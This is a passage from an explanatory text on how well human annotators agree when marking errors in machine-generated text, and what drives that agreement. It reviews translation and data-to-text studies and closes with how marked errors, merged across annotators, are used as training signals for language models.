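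A bias that all the annotators share is harder to detect because it makes them agree. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent evaluators a panel is equivalent to when its members' biases are correlated. If that correlation is 0.9, a panel of twelve reduces bias only as much as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.9) = 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging still shrinks their random error to 0.29 of one person's, so the average would be very repeatable but almost as biased as a single judgment.

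### Three annotators and four systems

In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) used the same marks to measure agreement on words, texts and systems. They tested language models that turn structured data into prose, such as weather forecasts, ice hockey reports and descriptions of phones. They chose 60 sets of data, 12 from each of five subjects, and collected one text per set from each of four systems. Three researchers involved in the project marked the errors in all 240 texts.

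The researchers had to mark the shortest stretch of text that represented each error and label it as an incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading or other. They ignored omissions, which removes one common source of disagreement about location. Song and colleagues then calculated Krippendorff's alpha separately for the label on each word, the number of errors in each text and each system's average number of errors.

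| Errors compared | Label on each word | Errors in each text | Average for each system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.369 | 0.578 | 0.902 |
| Incorrect fact | 0.370 | 0.549 | 0.810 |
| Not checkable | 0.399 | 0.530 | 0.498 |
| Misleading | 0.020 | 0.033 | −0.072 |
| Other | 0.342 | 0.710 | 0.871 |

The first row goes from poor to excellent agreement, although the marks stay the same. Comparing the number of errors per text, instead of the label on each word, ignores where the errors are. It also ignores disagreements about the type of error, which lower the 0.369 because two different labels on the same word count as a mismatch. An alpha that compared only whether each word was marked would probably be somewhat higher. The calculation changes too, since alpha treats close error counts as partial agreement but different labels as a complete mismatch. Only the step from texts to systems shows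 the effect of averaging alone, because the annotators, texts and version of alpha stay the same.

Song and colleagues say word-level agreement was low because misleading errors are subjective and error boundaries are hard to set. For example, one annotator might mark "5000 mAh" and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". Misleading errors can't be the main reason, because alpha for incorrect facts alone was 0.370. Boundaries probably matter, but we can't tell how much without a measure such as any-overlap F1.

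Averaging also helped less than the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Given a reliability of 0.578 for one text, the formula predicts about 0.99 for an average of 60 texts. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats such predictions as upper limits because raters are seldom fully interchangeable. Here, some of the agreement on individual texts may have come from subjects that were difficult for every system. Some annotators may also have consistently marked more errors than others, which alpha counts as disagreement however many texts are averaged.

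Averaging didn't improve agreement on two of the error types. Agreement on uncheckable statements was slightly lower for systems than for texts, and agreement on misleading statements fell from almost none to below chance. The annotators may have had different standards for these errors, or the systems may have made them at rates that were too similar.

### Does the 0.90 depend on having only four systems?

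Song and colleagues' description suggests that the alpha of 0.902 was calculated from only four averages per annotator, one for each system. Having so few systems makes the figure very uncertain, though it doesn't by itself raise alpha. The more serious problem is that the four systems fell into two widely separated pairs. In the published results, averaged over the five subjects, the better pair had 0.77 and 0.79 errors per text, and the worse pair had 1.98 and 2.56.

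With a gap that large, annotators can disagree about the order within each pair and still have a high alpha. Suppose one annotator's averages are those four numbers, and a second annotator swaps the scores of the two better systems and the scores of the two worse systems. They disagree about which system is best and which is worst, yet alpha is 0.88. An alpha of 0.90 is therefore good evidence that the three researchers agreed on which two systems were better, but weak evidence that they agreed on the full ranking.

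If Song and colleagues instead compared 20 averages, one for each system in each subject, the figure would be less fragile, but some of the agreement would be about which subjects were difficult. The worst system averaged 4.47 errors in an ice hockey report and 0.92 in an encyclopedia-style description, and annotators would almost certainly notice a difference that large.

Other studies also suggest that agreement depends on which systems people compare. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found substantially higher agreement between experts when it limited the comparison to one good, one middling and one poor system instead of all six. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested how well rankings from part of their data matched the ranking from all of it. Under the same instructions, the match was 0.96 in a trial with four translation systems and 0.80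 in one with ten. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the choice of systems and partly to the annotators.

The general pattern in Song and colleagues' study also held beyond the four systems, however, when they had two language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, mark errors in texts from 14 systems. Correlations between the two models were 0.58 for words, 0.67 for texts and 0.96 for systems. All three are Pearson correlations, so the rise doesn't come from switching coefficients. But Pearson correlation doesn't reflect differences in how harsh the markers are, which the researchers' alpha included.

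The evidence supports the conclusion that similar researchers would probably separate the two better systems from the two worse ones again. Song and colleagues go further, concluding that disagreement about boundaries and misleading errors doesn't compromise "the validity of the final model rankings". Anyone correcting the texts would still be relying on marks with an alpha of 0.37.

### Are holistic judgments more reliable than marks?

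Kasner and colleagues accept that marking spans leaves more room for subjectivity than assigning simple labels or scores, though they think the extra detail is worth it. Many researchers would agree that overall judgments are more reliable. A fair test would compare both kinds of judgment using the same people, the same texts, the same amount of averaging and comparable coefficients. The table shows how the main available comparisons measure up to these conditions.

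| Comparison | Same people | Same texts | Same averaging | Comparable coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lommel and colleagues: marked words and WMT's sentence judgments | No | Some | Yes | Partly |
| Maynez and colleagues: unfaithful words and the truth of summaries | Yes | Some | Yes | Partly |
| RAGTruth: hallucinated spans and whole answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Almaghout and colleagues: ESA marks and ESA scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
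| Yan and colleagues: marked spans and segments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Song and colleagues: labels on words and averages for systems | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Kocmi and colleagues: scores computed from ESA marks and direct ESA scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last comparison, the only one that meets all four conditions, holistic scores were slightly closer to WMT's MQM scores in both groups of annotators. But turning the marks into scores removes their location, so this comparison can't show whether people agree less on where errors are. It also measures how well each kind of score matches a third group's scores, not how well the annotators match each other.

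Song and colleagues' annotators only marked errors, and the researchers counted the marks. The figures of 0.37 and 0.90 therefore come from two ways of using the same marks, and neither involves a holistic judgment.

The RAGTruth comparison comes closer to testing the claim, but its percentages aren't corrected for chance. If both annotators found hallucinations in half of the answers, their 91.8% agreement on whole answers would give a kappa of 0.84. If they found them in one answer in ten, it would give 0.54. Without a similar correction for the spans, we can't tell how much agreement on spans differs from agreement on whole answers, or even which is higher.

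Using alpha for both judgments wouldn't completely solve the problem. In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) point out that an acceptable alpha varies greatly with the task and with how researchers measure the distance between two annotations. They propose estimating the share of those distances that are significantly smaller than chance would produce. That share would mean the same thing for marks and for scores, although researchers would still have to choose a sensible distance measure for each.

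The broad claim may be true, but the evidence for it is weak. There is much better evidence that averages over many texts are more reliable than judgments of single texts. Holistic scores of single segments are often unreliable too, as in WMT's 2025 ESA data.

### Evidence in favour of marking

However, in Krishna and colleagues' study of long summaries, scores based on labels for pre-cut clauses varied less between annotators than ratings of whole summaries did, though different people did the two tasks. This supports judging smaller pieces of text, not letting people mark whatever they like.

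*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) is a more direct challenge, because its annotators did place their own marks. They saw two translations side by side and either marked the errors in both or only judged which was better. Agreement was higher when they marked errors, but only fair with either method. The figures compare scores, so they show that marking errors can make judgments of quality more consistent even if annotators don't mark the same words.

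Marking errors first may also improve the overall score an annotator gives afterwards. Kocmi and colleagues designed ESA so that annotators mark errors before scoring, expecting the marks to remind them of the errors they had found. Scores from their two ESA groups had rank correlations of 0.23 and 0.25 with WMT's MQM scores, compared with 0.21 for direct scores from people who hadn't marked anything. The improvement is small, and the direct scores came from different people working under different conditions from the ESA groups. Kocmi and colleagues couldn't repeat the direct scoring to see how well those annotators agreed with each other, so the effect on agreement is untested.

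### Agreeing because of length or fluency

Annotators can also agree on scores because they respond to the same superficial feature of the texts. Length can make scores agree even when nobody judges it. The MQM formula adds up errors without dividing by segment length, so, as Kocmi and colleagues note, a translation that scores −10 would score −20 if the same text appeared twice.

Suppose two annotators mark words at random, each with a one-in-fifty chance of marking any given word. Half the texts have 50 words and the other half have 400. On average, each annotator will mark one word in a short text and eight in a long one. Their error counts will correlate at about 0.74 across the texts, although their agreement on which words are wrong is no better than chance. Dividing each count by the text's length would remove this correlation.

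Length seems to matter much less when people give scores directly. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, ESA scores correlated at −0.16 with the length of the original and −0.06 with the length of the translation. Even these weak correlations may be partly justified, because longer passages have more room for real errors.

There is better evidence that fluency influences direct scores. Kocmi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Martindale and Carpuat for the finding that such scores depend more on how well a translation reads than on whether it keeps the meaning. Their own data also suggest this. WMT's direct scores placed the human translation in the second group of systems, while its MQM scores placed it clearly first. About 60% of the errors that MQM annotators found in the human translation concerned fluency or style, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that direct scores are more sensitive to these.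 If so, two people could give similar scores because both noticed the same awkward phrasing, even if both missed a wrong date in a smoother sentence.

High reliability doesn't show what raters based their scores on. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared three experts with five crowd workers who rated the same summaries. For coherence, the experts' average rating had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd workers' 0.83, but the two panels' ratings weren't interchangeable. For consistency, which in summaries usually means faithfulness to the source, a single crowd worker had a reliability of only 0.50, compared with 0.90 for a single expert. Averaging the five crowd workers' ratings raised their reliability to 0.83. Most researchers would accept that figure, but it can't show whether the crowd workers had checked the facts or responded to something else they all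 noticed.

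## What raises agreement on location

A change to the annotation process can raise agreement by helping people find the same real errors, or by leading them to make the same marks whether or not those marks are right. For example, if someone told Ines and Paul that the leaflet's "1932" looked suspicious, both might mark it without thinking further. The best tests of a change therefore compare people who have not seen the same suggestions.

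### Revising a first set of marks

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley and colleagues tested whether a second pass helps. Three professional translators marked errors in each document, which contained news translations from WMT's 2023 campaign. They then received marked copies of the same translations and could delete, change or add marks. One of the three revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. Separately, two of the three revised marks from automatic error finders. The researchers didn't tell the translators where any of the marks came from.

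The results in the table are percentages of the original marks, so 100% in the last column would mean one new mark for every original one.

| Translations | Whose marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | Own | 81.3% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 30.1% |
| Chinese to English | A colleague's | 61.9% | 12.8% | 25.3% | 59.2% |
| Chinese to English | A machine's | 48.0% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 173.8% |
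| English to German | Own | 83.4% | 6.4% | 10.2% | 41.0% |
| English to German | A colleague's | 67.3% | 11.7% | 20.9% | 54.6% |
| English to German | A machine's | 47.5% | 27.6% | 24.9% | 202.1% |

On a second pass, translators deleted about a tenth of their own marks but added three or four times as many as they deleted. They also accepted most of a colleague's marks, including many they had presumably not made themselves. Riley and colleagues infer that the main benefit of a second pass is finding missed errors, which suggests that oversights cause much of the disagreement between annotators.

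The new marks could instead have been quibbles that the translators added because they had a second chance to find fault. To check, Riley and colleagues compared the translator who revised their own marks with each of the two who had swapped. The translator who revised their own marks never saw the others' marks, so copying can't explain any rise in agreement. The table gives character F1.

| Comparison | Neither set revised | Both sets revised |
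|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, first colleague | 0.306 | 0.359 |
| Chinese to English, second colleague | 0.322 | 0.372 |
| English to German, first colleague | 0.324 | 0.394 |
| English to German, second colleague | 0.348 | 0.384 |

Agreement rose in every comparison, by 0.04 to 0.07. A little of this rise is probably due to chance, because the revised sets contained roughly 19% to 34% more marks, and more marks overlap more often. If the translators had marked 10% of the characters at first, the extra marks would add about 0.02 to F1 without improving kappa. The rest of the rise suggests that many of the new marks were on errors that someone else had found independently.

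Agreement on which of two translations was better also rose, from about 53% to 57% for Chinese to English and from about 57% to 65% for English to German. So the second pass seems to have made the annotations more accurate as well as more alike. But F1 stayed below 0.40, so most of the disagreement about location remained after two readings by professionals.

### Planted errors and anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Someone revising a set of marks may accept a false mark because it is already there.

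Riley and colleagues tested for this with one document in each language pair. In every segment of every translation, they randomly chose one or two words that none of the three translators had marked, labelled them as a major error of a random type, and mixed these planted marks in with one translator's real ones. A careful reviser should have deleted almost all of the planted marks.

On average, translators revising the Chinese–English document kept 12.8% of them unchanged, and those revising the English–German one kept 24.8%. A few very trusting people raised these averages. The median translator kept 8.8% in the first document and 13.5% in the second, but one English–German translator kept 78.8%.

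Most revisers were clearly reading critically, since they kept a much larger share of their colleagues' real marks than of the planted errors. But the planted errors were also easy to reject, because a random word with a random label looks odd. A false mark on "1932" in the leaflet would look reasonable, so revisers would presumably keep more false marks of that kind.

Anchoring makes agreement hard to interpret when two people start from the same suggestions. Suppose a machine gives two annotators the same ten marks, and each keeps eight at random, without reading the text, and adds none. They will share 6.4 marks on average, so their average F1 will be 2 × 6.4 / (8 + 8) = 0.80. This is about twice what professional translators typically reach when they work without suggestions. The F1 would be the same even if all ten marks were wrong.

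### Starting from a machine's marks

The automatic error finders in Riley and colleagues' study were GEMBA-MQM, which prompts the language model GPT-4, and a version of AutoMQM, which uses a Gemini model trained on earlier MQM data. People working from scratch found 2.7 times as many errors as these systems did. The translators who revised the machine marks made up for the shortfall by adding many of their own.

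Two translators agreed more on the location of errors when each had revised a different machine's marks than when they marked errors from scratch. Their character F1 was 0.380 rather than 0.315 for Chinese to English, and 0.422 rather than 0.353 for English to German. The two machines may make some of the same mistakes, in which case anchoring on their marks could account for part of the rise.

Riley and colleagues therefore also compared these translators with others who had revised only human marks. Starting from a machine's marks raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.06 in three of the four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth, so at least some of the benefit seems to be real. Revising a machine's marks also took slightly less time than marking from scratch.

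Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried the same idea with ESA. They gave 21 professional translators English-to-German translations that already had GEMBA's marks on them. The translators edited the marks and then scored each segment. Everyone who worked on a segment started from the same marks, unlike the two translators in Riley and colleagues' comparison.

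| | ESA from scratch | ESA with machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Correlation between annotators' direct scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Correlation between scores computed from their marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Planted translation errors that annotators marked | 56% | 71% |

Agreement doubled on scores computed from the marks, but this is weak evidence that the annotators found the same errors. GEMBA supplied 1.51 marks per segment, so most of the final marks probably came from it. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the increase in agreement to the shared starting marks, and they don't report how much the final marks overlapped.

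The researchers are more confident about the direct scores, because the annotators chose these themselves. But the annotators were looking at much the same marks when they chose them, and the average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7, so the marks probably influenced the scores. Better evidence comes from comparing them with scores from WMT's MQM annotators, who hadn't seen GEMBA's suggestions. The assisted annotators' direct scores matched the WMT scores more closely than ordinary ESA scores did. This suggests that the assistance made the scores more accurate, although it doesn't show that the marks were in the right places.

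The researchers in this study used random words to plant real errors, as in the original ESA experiment, and made sure the machine left them unmarked. Assisted annotators marked these errors more often than unassisted annotators did, so the machine's marks evidently didn't stop them from reading the rest of the text. They also became warier after seeing a damaged document, accepting 84% of the machine's marks in the document just before it and 73% in the one just after. Whether someone accepts a mark may therefore depend partly on how much they trust its source at that moment.

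One result suggests that a machine's bias can carry over into human judgments. GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, and the assisted annotators both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method may favour systems built on the same model as the error finder.

They also suggest telling annotators not to correct a machine's mark if it is roughly in the right place, because its exact position doesn't affect an ESA score. This would save time, but two annotators who followed the advice would have identical boundaries that neither had chosen. A researcher who later used the marks to study location could mistake this for excellent agreement.

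### Comparing translations side by side

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* tested whether people mark errors more consistently when they see two translations of the same text together. Professional translators marked errors in news translations using MQM, first one translation at a time and later in pairs. Agreement on which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.218 to 0.251 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.359 for English to German.

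These alphas don't measure agreement on location, but the study also examined whether each annotator marked the same error the same way in two translations. If both translations called the Covid pandemic "the new crown epidemic", for example, an annotator who marked "new crown" in one should normally mark it in the other. The researchers lined up the wording that two translations shared, found the marks within it, and calculated how often an annotator marked the same span in both.

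| Translations compared | Marked one at a time | Marked side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, shown together | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| Chinese to English, not shown together | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English to German, shown together | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| English to German, not shown together | 45.6% | 63.5% |

The figures for translations marked one at a time are surprisingly low, given that the same person was judging the same words as a translation of the same original. Sometimes the surrounding text may have made a phrase wrong in only one version. Otherwise, the annotator most likely missed the error once or changed their mind about whether it was worth marking.

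Side-by-side marking reduces both problems, because seeing an error in one translation prompts the annotator to look for it in the other. This makes annotators more consistent with themselves, but not necessarily with each other. If Ines marked "1932" in two versions of the leaflet and Paul marked "1934" in both, each would be consistent, but they would disagree as much as before.

Annotators also became more consistent on translations they had not seen side by side. The researchers suggest that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' standards. Experience may have helped too, because the same annotators had marked the translations one at a time in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024.

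Some evidence suggests that side-by-side marking uncovers real errors. In the Chinese–English translations, annotators marked 3,027 major accuracy errors, up from 2,120. Part of the increase came from annotators putting the same errors in different categories, but when the researchers reviewed 50 segments, they found many accuracy errors that had gone unmarked the first time. The total number of marks fell from about 13,300 to 9,800, and style marks fell by more than half. The layout thus seems to have made annotators more lenient about style as well as less likely to miss serious errors.

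In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar and colleagues showed annotators up to four English-to-Japanese translations at once. The average difference between two annotators' scores was 20.0 points with one translation on the screen, 19.0 with two, 17.0 with three and 19.0 with four. Three seems to work best, but annotators also marked fewer errors with three (1.5 per segment, down from 1.9) and gave higher scores, which may explain some of the improvement. The study doesn't report whether the annotators' error marks overlapped more.

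### Choosing annotators and giving them time

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of annotators may matter more than the annotation scheme. They had two new groups mark errors in English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign. In-house evaluators, all native Russian speakers with advanced English, used ESA. Thirteen professional translators who had passed a test and an interview used RATE, the researchers' own scheme, which has eleven types of error and five levels of severity.

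| Annotators | Median time per segment | Marks per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators, using ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, using RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house evaluators marked about five times as many errors as WMT's annotators under nearly the same scheme. But they took more than four times as long, had extra examples in their instructions, and saw eight translations of each segment together, whereas standard ESA shows one. Any of these differences could have helped. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would use the same annotators for every scheme, which they couldn't afford.

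The marks made by the RATE group's professionals covered 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, while WMT's covered only 21% of the RATE group's. The 90% may overstate the overlap, because the calculation counts a segment as 100% covered if WMT's annotators marked nothing in it. They averaged 0.65 marks per segment, so they must have left at least 35% of segments unmarked. If the 90% is an average over segments, coverage of the remaining segments was at most (0.90 − 0.35) / 0.65, or 85%. Some of that coverage will be accidental, because the professionals marked so much more.

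None of this shows that better annotators agree more with each other. Pairs of in-house evaluators had a 59% overlap by the same method, but Popov and colleagues don't report the overlap for pairs of WMT annotators. Careful readers should miss fewer errors, which would raise agreement, but they may also notice more borderline problems to disagree about.

Researchers sometimes raise agreement by removing annotators who stand out. The side-by-side study excluded one Chinese–English annotator, mainly for marking far more errors than anyone else, and this exclusion left 220 of the 377 segments. It may have been justified, but an annotator who marks more errors than others isn't necessarily doing poor work. One of Popov and colleagues' professionals would have stood out in the same way among WMT's annotators.

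Almaghout and colleagues propose using a language model to find annotations that need checking. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, where scores from two rounds of human annotation hardly agreed, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores agreed much better with one round than with the other. That is a good reason to check the other round, but not to discard it automatically, since the model and the annotators it agreed with more might share a bias.

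### Instructions, training and discussion

Some annotation schemes do little to make people agree. Kocmi and colleagues distinguish "descriptive" instructions, which encourage annotators to record their own view, from "prescriptive" ones, which ask everyone to apply the same standard. They consider free error marking, as in ESA, descriptive, and classifying errors under a fixed scheme prescriptive. Low agreement under descriptive instructions partly results from the design. If a project needs matching boundaries, its instructions have to specify where a mark should start and end.

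*Contrastive ESA* includes a small test of better instructions. Annotators who had already worked with ESA received clearer guidelines, a longer tutorial and a scale with a description for each range of scores. The average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, and marks per segment rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The new guidelines drop the statement that marking the general area of an error is enough, but they add no rule about boundaries. The test can't show whether the instructions improved agreement on location, because it measured agreement only on scores and changed the guidelines, tutorial and scale together.

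Annotators can disagree about omissions even when a rule settles where to mark them. ESA's tag for missing content spares annotators from choosing between the words on either side of the gap. Yet in WMT's 2025 data, Almaghout and colleagues found an F1 of only 0.20 between annotators for missing content. Annotators still have to notice that something is missing and decide that it matters. The tag can also hide disagreement, because two people who notice different omissions will both mark it. Popov and colleagues let annotators highlight the missing words in the original text instead, which would distinguish the two omissions.

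Training alone doesn't guarantee good agreement. Almaghout and colleagues' professional annotators, who worked across 70 language pairs, had written guidelines and training for the task but still agreed poorly on their marks. The researchers call for clearer guidelines, better training and less tiring work, but they didn't test these changes. The two *MisSpans* annotators agreed unusually well after training, but they were also experts with a source to check against. A more convincing test would have the same people mark similar texts before and after training.

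Discussion can raise agreement greatly, as it did for the hallucination labels in *FaithBench*, but some of the rise may come from persuasion. Researchers could distinguish persuasion from lasting improvement by letting annotators discuss one set of texts and then measuring their agreement on a new set they mark alone.

### Snapping marks to words or clauses

Researchers can also snap the marks afterwards, extending each one to the edges of the word or clause that contains it. If one annotator highlights a whole misspelled word and another highlights only the wrong letter, snapping to words makes the marks identical and loses nothing important. Snapping to words wouldn't reconcile Ines's "was" with Paul's "men was working", but snapping to clauses would.

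Snapping marks to whole clauses can raise F1 even when agreement beyond chance falls. The leaflet has four main clauses. After snapping, Ines has marked the first and third, and Paul has marked the second, third and fourth. Their word F1 rises from 0.25 to 0.40. But Ines has now marked half of the words and Paul three quarters, so chance alone would give an F1 of 0.60, and their kappa falls from 0.19 to −0.50. The effect would usually be weaker in real texts, because few have an error in every clause. Anyone who snaps marks to larger units should still recalculate chance agreement.

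Almaghout and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much fixing boundaries could raise agreement. F1 for any overlap was only 0.08 higher than F1 for characters in WMT's 2023 MQM data, and only 0.02 higher in the 2025 ESA data. These gaps aren't exact limits, because the two measures weight long marks differently, but they suggest that snapping marks to whole words would help only a little. It would probably help more with data like Magdy and colleagues' Arabic translations, where most of the disagreement was about boundaries.

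### Which remedy suits which mismatch

The table shows what each remedy can do about the four causes of mismatched marks. The entries for oversights have the most evidence. Many of the others are inferred from how the remedy works, and nobody in these studies tested them separately.

| Remedy | Oversight | Threshold | Boundary | Several valid locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising a first set of marks | Helps | Little effect | Little effect | No |
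| Starting from a machine's marks | Helps if the machine found the error | Mostly through anchoring | Mostly through anchoring | Only through anchoring |
| Marking side by side | Helps | May shift it | Makes each person more consistent | No |
| Choosing annotators and allowing more time | Helps | Only if they share a standard | No | No |
| Instructions and training | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Only by imposing a convention |
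| Discussion | Helps | Helps, partly by persuasion | Helps | Can reveal them |
| Snapping | No | No | Helps | No |

A project should therefore find out why its annotators disagree before paying for a remedy. It can usually do this by having them review a small sample of mismatches together and write down the correction behind each mark. If most of the mismatches are oversights, a second pass is worth paying for. If the annotators mainly disagree about phrases like "very unique", a second pass may only produce more disagreements of the same kind.

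When an error has several valid locations, it may be better to let annotators record more than one. Popov and colleagues' software lets annotators link marks in different parts of a text and add a comment, for example when a translation uses two names for the same thing. Popov and colleagues don't report whether this raised agreement. But with such a tool, Ines and Paul could each link "1932" to "1934" and write that the dates conflict. Their marks would then match without either having to guess which year was wrong, and the leaflet's editor would know to check both.

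## Training AI systems on marked errors

Developers use people's judgments of an AI system's output to train, test and correct the system. A judgment used in any of these ways is an oversight signal. If a language model had written the leaflet about the bridge, Ines's grade of 70 and her mark on "1932" could be oversight signals. The grade and the mark would train the model in different ways, and disagreement between annotators would affect them differently.

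### From a mark to a training signal

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes those probabilities.

The most direct use of a mark is to penalise the marked words. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, adjusted a translation system to make this sum as large as possible:

sum over all words of (weight × log of the word's probability)

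They gave each marked word a weight of −0.5 and each unmarked word a weight of +0.5, so training made marked words less likely and unmarked words more likely. With Ines's marks, "1932" and "was" would get −0.5 and the leaflet's other 38 words would get +0.5.

When annotators mark errors in reasoning, they often label steps instead of words. The text is already split into steps, so they can't disagree about boundaries. A separate model, called a process reward model, learns from these labels to predict whether each step is right. Developers use its predictions to choose the best of several solutions or to reward the system that wrote them.

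Marks can also be used to produce a corrected version of the text. Training then makes the system more likely to produce this version, or teaches it to prefer this version to the original. The rewrite includes the correction the annotator had in mind, which a mark leaves out.

An overall judgment is less specific than a marked error. People typically choose the better of two outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If Paul prefers another version of the leaflet, his choice doesn't show whether he objected to the dates, the grammar or "very unique". The system has to infer this from many other comparisons, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem.

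*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that comes close to isolating the benefit of marking where errors occur. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write less toxic text, using scores from an automatic toxicity detector. One version received a single reward for the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the change in the toxicity score. These rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed mainly in where the reward arrived. Toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each version, which may explain some of the gap. The marks came from one consistent detector, not from people,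 so the result doesn't show how much location helps when annotators disagree.

### What disagreement does to a penalty

In two of the large translation collections described earlier, character F1 between annotators was 0.43. Suppose Ines and Paul agree at this level and mark equal numbers of characters. Precision and recall are then both 0.43, so Paul leaves unmarked 57% of the characters that Ines marked. A system trained on Ines's marks would be penalised for those characters. With Kreutzer and colleagues' weights, a system trained on Paul's marks would be rewarded for them.

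All of Ines's penalties could be deserved even though the F1 between her marks and Paul's is only about 0.43. Suppose each of them notices any given error with a probability of 0.43, independently of the other, and neither ever marks anything that is correct. Paul will then have marked about 43% of what Ines marked, which again gives an F1 of about 0.43. The harm in this case comes from the 57% of real errors that Ines missed, because training rewards them as if they were correct.

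Real annotators probably fall between these extremes. Translators in the study by Riley and colleagues deleted only 21% to 25% of another translator's marks, though anchoring may partly explain the low rate.

Training can still work when annotators miss many errors, as long as they miss them at random. Suppose a system translates a certain word wrongly half the time, and annotators mark the wrong version in 43% of cases. Its average weight is 0.57 × 0.5 − 0.43 × 0.5 = +0.07, while the correct version gets +0.5. Both weights are positive, but raising one version's probability lowers the other's. The sum above is largest when each version's probability is proportional to its frequency times its average weight, so the wrong version falls from 50% to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.50), or about 12%, compared with zero if annotators had marked every error.

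Systematic disagreement is worse. Suppose the wrong version reads smoothly and annotators never mark it, but they mark the correct version as clumsy 10% of the time. The average weight is now +0.5 for the wrong version and +0.4 for the correct one, and the wrong version rises from 50% to about 56%. More marks from similar annotators would only make this result more certain.

Random errors still have a cost, because they make each training update less informative. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* works this out for step labels that flip between right and wrong with a fixed probability η. If q is the true probability that a step is right, the average squared size of the update is proportional to

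(1 − 4η) × q × (1 − q) + η

For a step that is certainly right, q is 1 and the first part of the formula is zero. With clean labels, a model that already predicts this perfectly would stop changing, as it should. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the formula gives 0.2, and all of that is noise. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the fixed flip rate as a simplification, since some steps are harder to label than others.

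### Merging several people's marks

When several people mark the same text, developers usually have to combine their marks before training. For example, one person might mark words 1–3, another words 3–5 and a third nothing.

| Words | Marked by | Union | Majority | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A | wrong | not wrong | 0.33 |
| 3 | A and B | wrong | wrong | 0.67 |
| 4–5 | B | wrong | not wrong | 0.33 |

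The union counts a word as wrong if anyone marked it. This keeps errors that some people missed but also includes every false mark, and the marked area can only grow as more people take part.

The majority label covers only word 3, although no annotator marked that word by itself. If word 3 is a preposition between two phrases, annotators A and B may each have marked it only because it was next to the phrase they objected to. Training on this label would then penalise the preposition and reward both phrases.

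A word's soft label is the share of annotators who marked it. Under Kreutzer and colleagues' scheme, the word's average weight is 0.5 minus this share. Word 3 therefore gets −0.17, while the other four marked words still get a reward, but a smaller one (+0.17) than words that nobody marked (+0.5). Using these weights is equivalent to training on all three people's marks and averaging the results.

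Soft labels don't record why people disagreed. If all three annotators noticed the same problem but marked different words, each of those words would get a label of only 0.33. A separate label for the whole passage would show that all three had found an error.

Models of annotator reliability give some people's marks more weight than others'. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes Dawid and Skene's 1979 approach, which estimates the true labels and each person's reliability together.

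1. Start with a guess at which words are wrong, such as the majority label.
2. Estimate how often each annotator marks words that are wrong and words that are right.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each word is wrong.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose that, after many texts, the method estimates that one word in ten is wrong. It finds that A marks 80% of wrong words and 2% of right ones, B marks 50% and 10%, and C marks 30% and 1%. For word 1, which only A marked, the odds of being wrong are

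(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.80 / 0.02) × (0.50 / 0.90) × (0.70 / 0.99) = 1.75

That is a probability of 0.64. The same calculation gives word 3 a probability of 0.94, and words 4 and 5 a probability of 0.07. The most likely error is words 1–3, as A marked it.

This result depends on each word having one true label and on annotators making mistakes independently. If B's correction is as good as A's, the method will wrongly treat B as unreliable. If A and B share a bias, it may overestimate the reliability of both. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* therefore tries to separate differences of interpretation from other sources of disagreement.

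Developers can also use agreement to decide which labels to trust. *DC-W2S* (2026) scores each step of reasoning about biology by how closely several automatic labellers agree and whether they judge similar steps consistently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five overall preferences for each pair of answers and excluded a pair from training if even the three closest judgments were more than two points apart.

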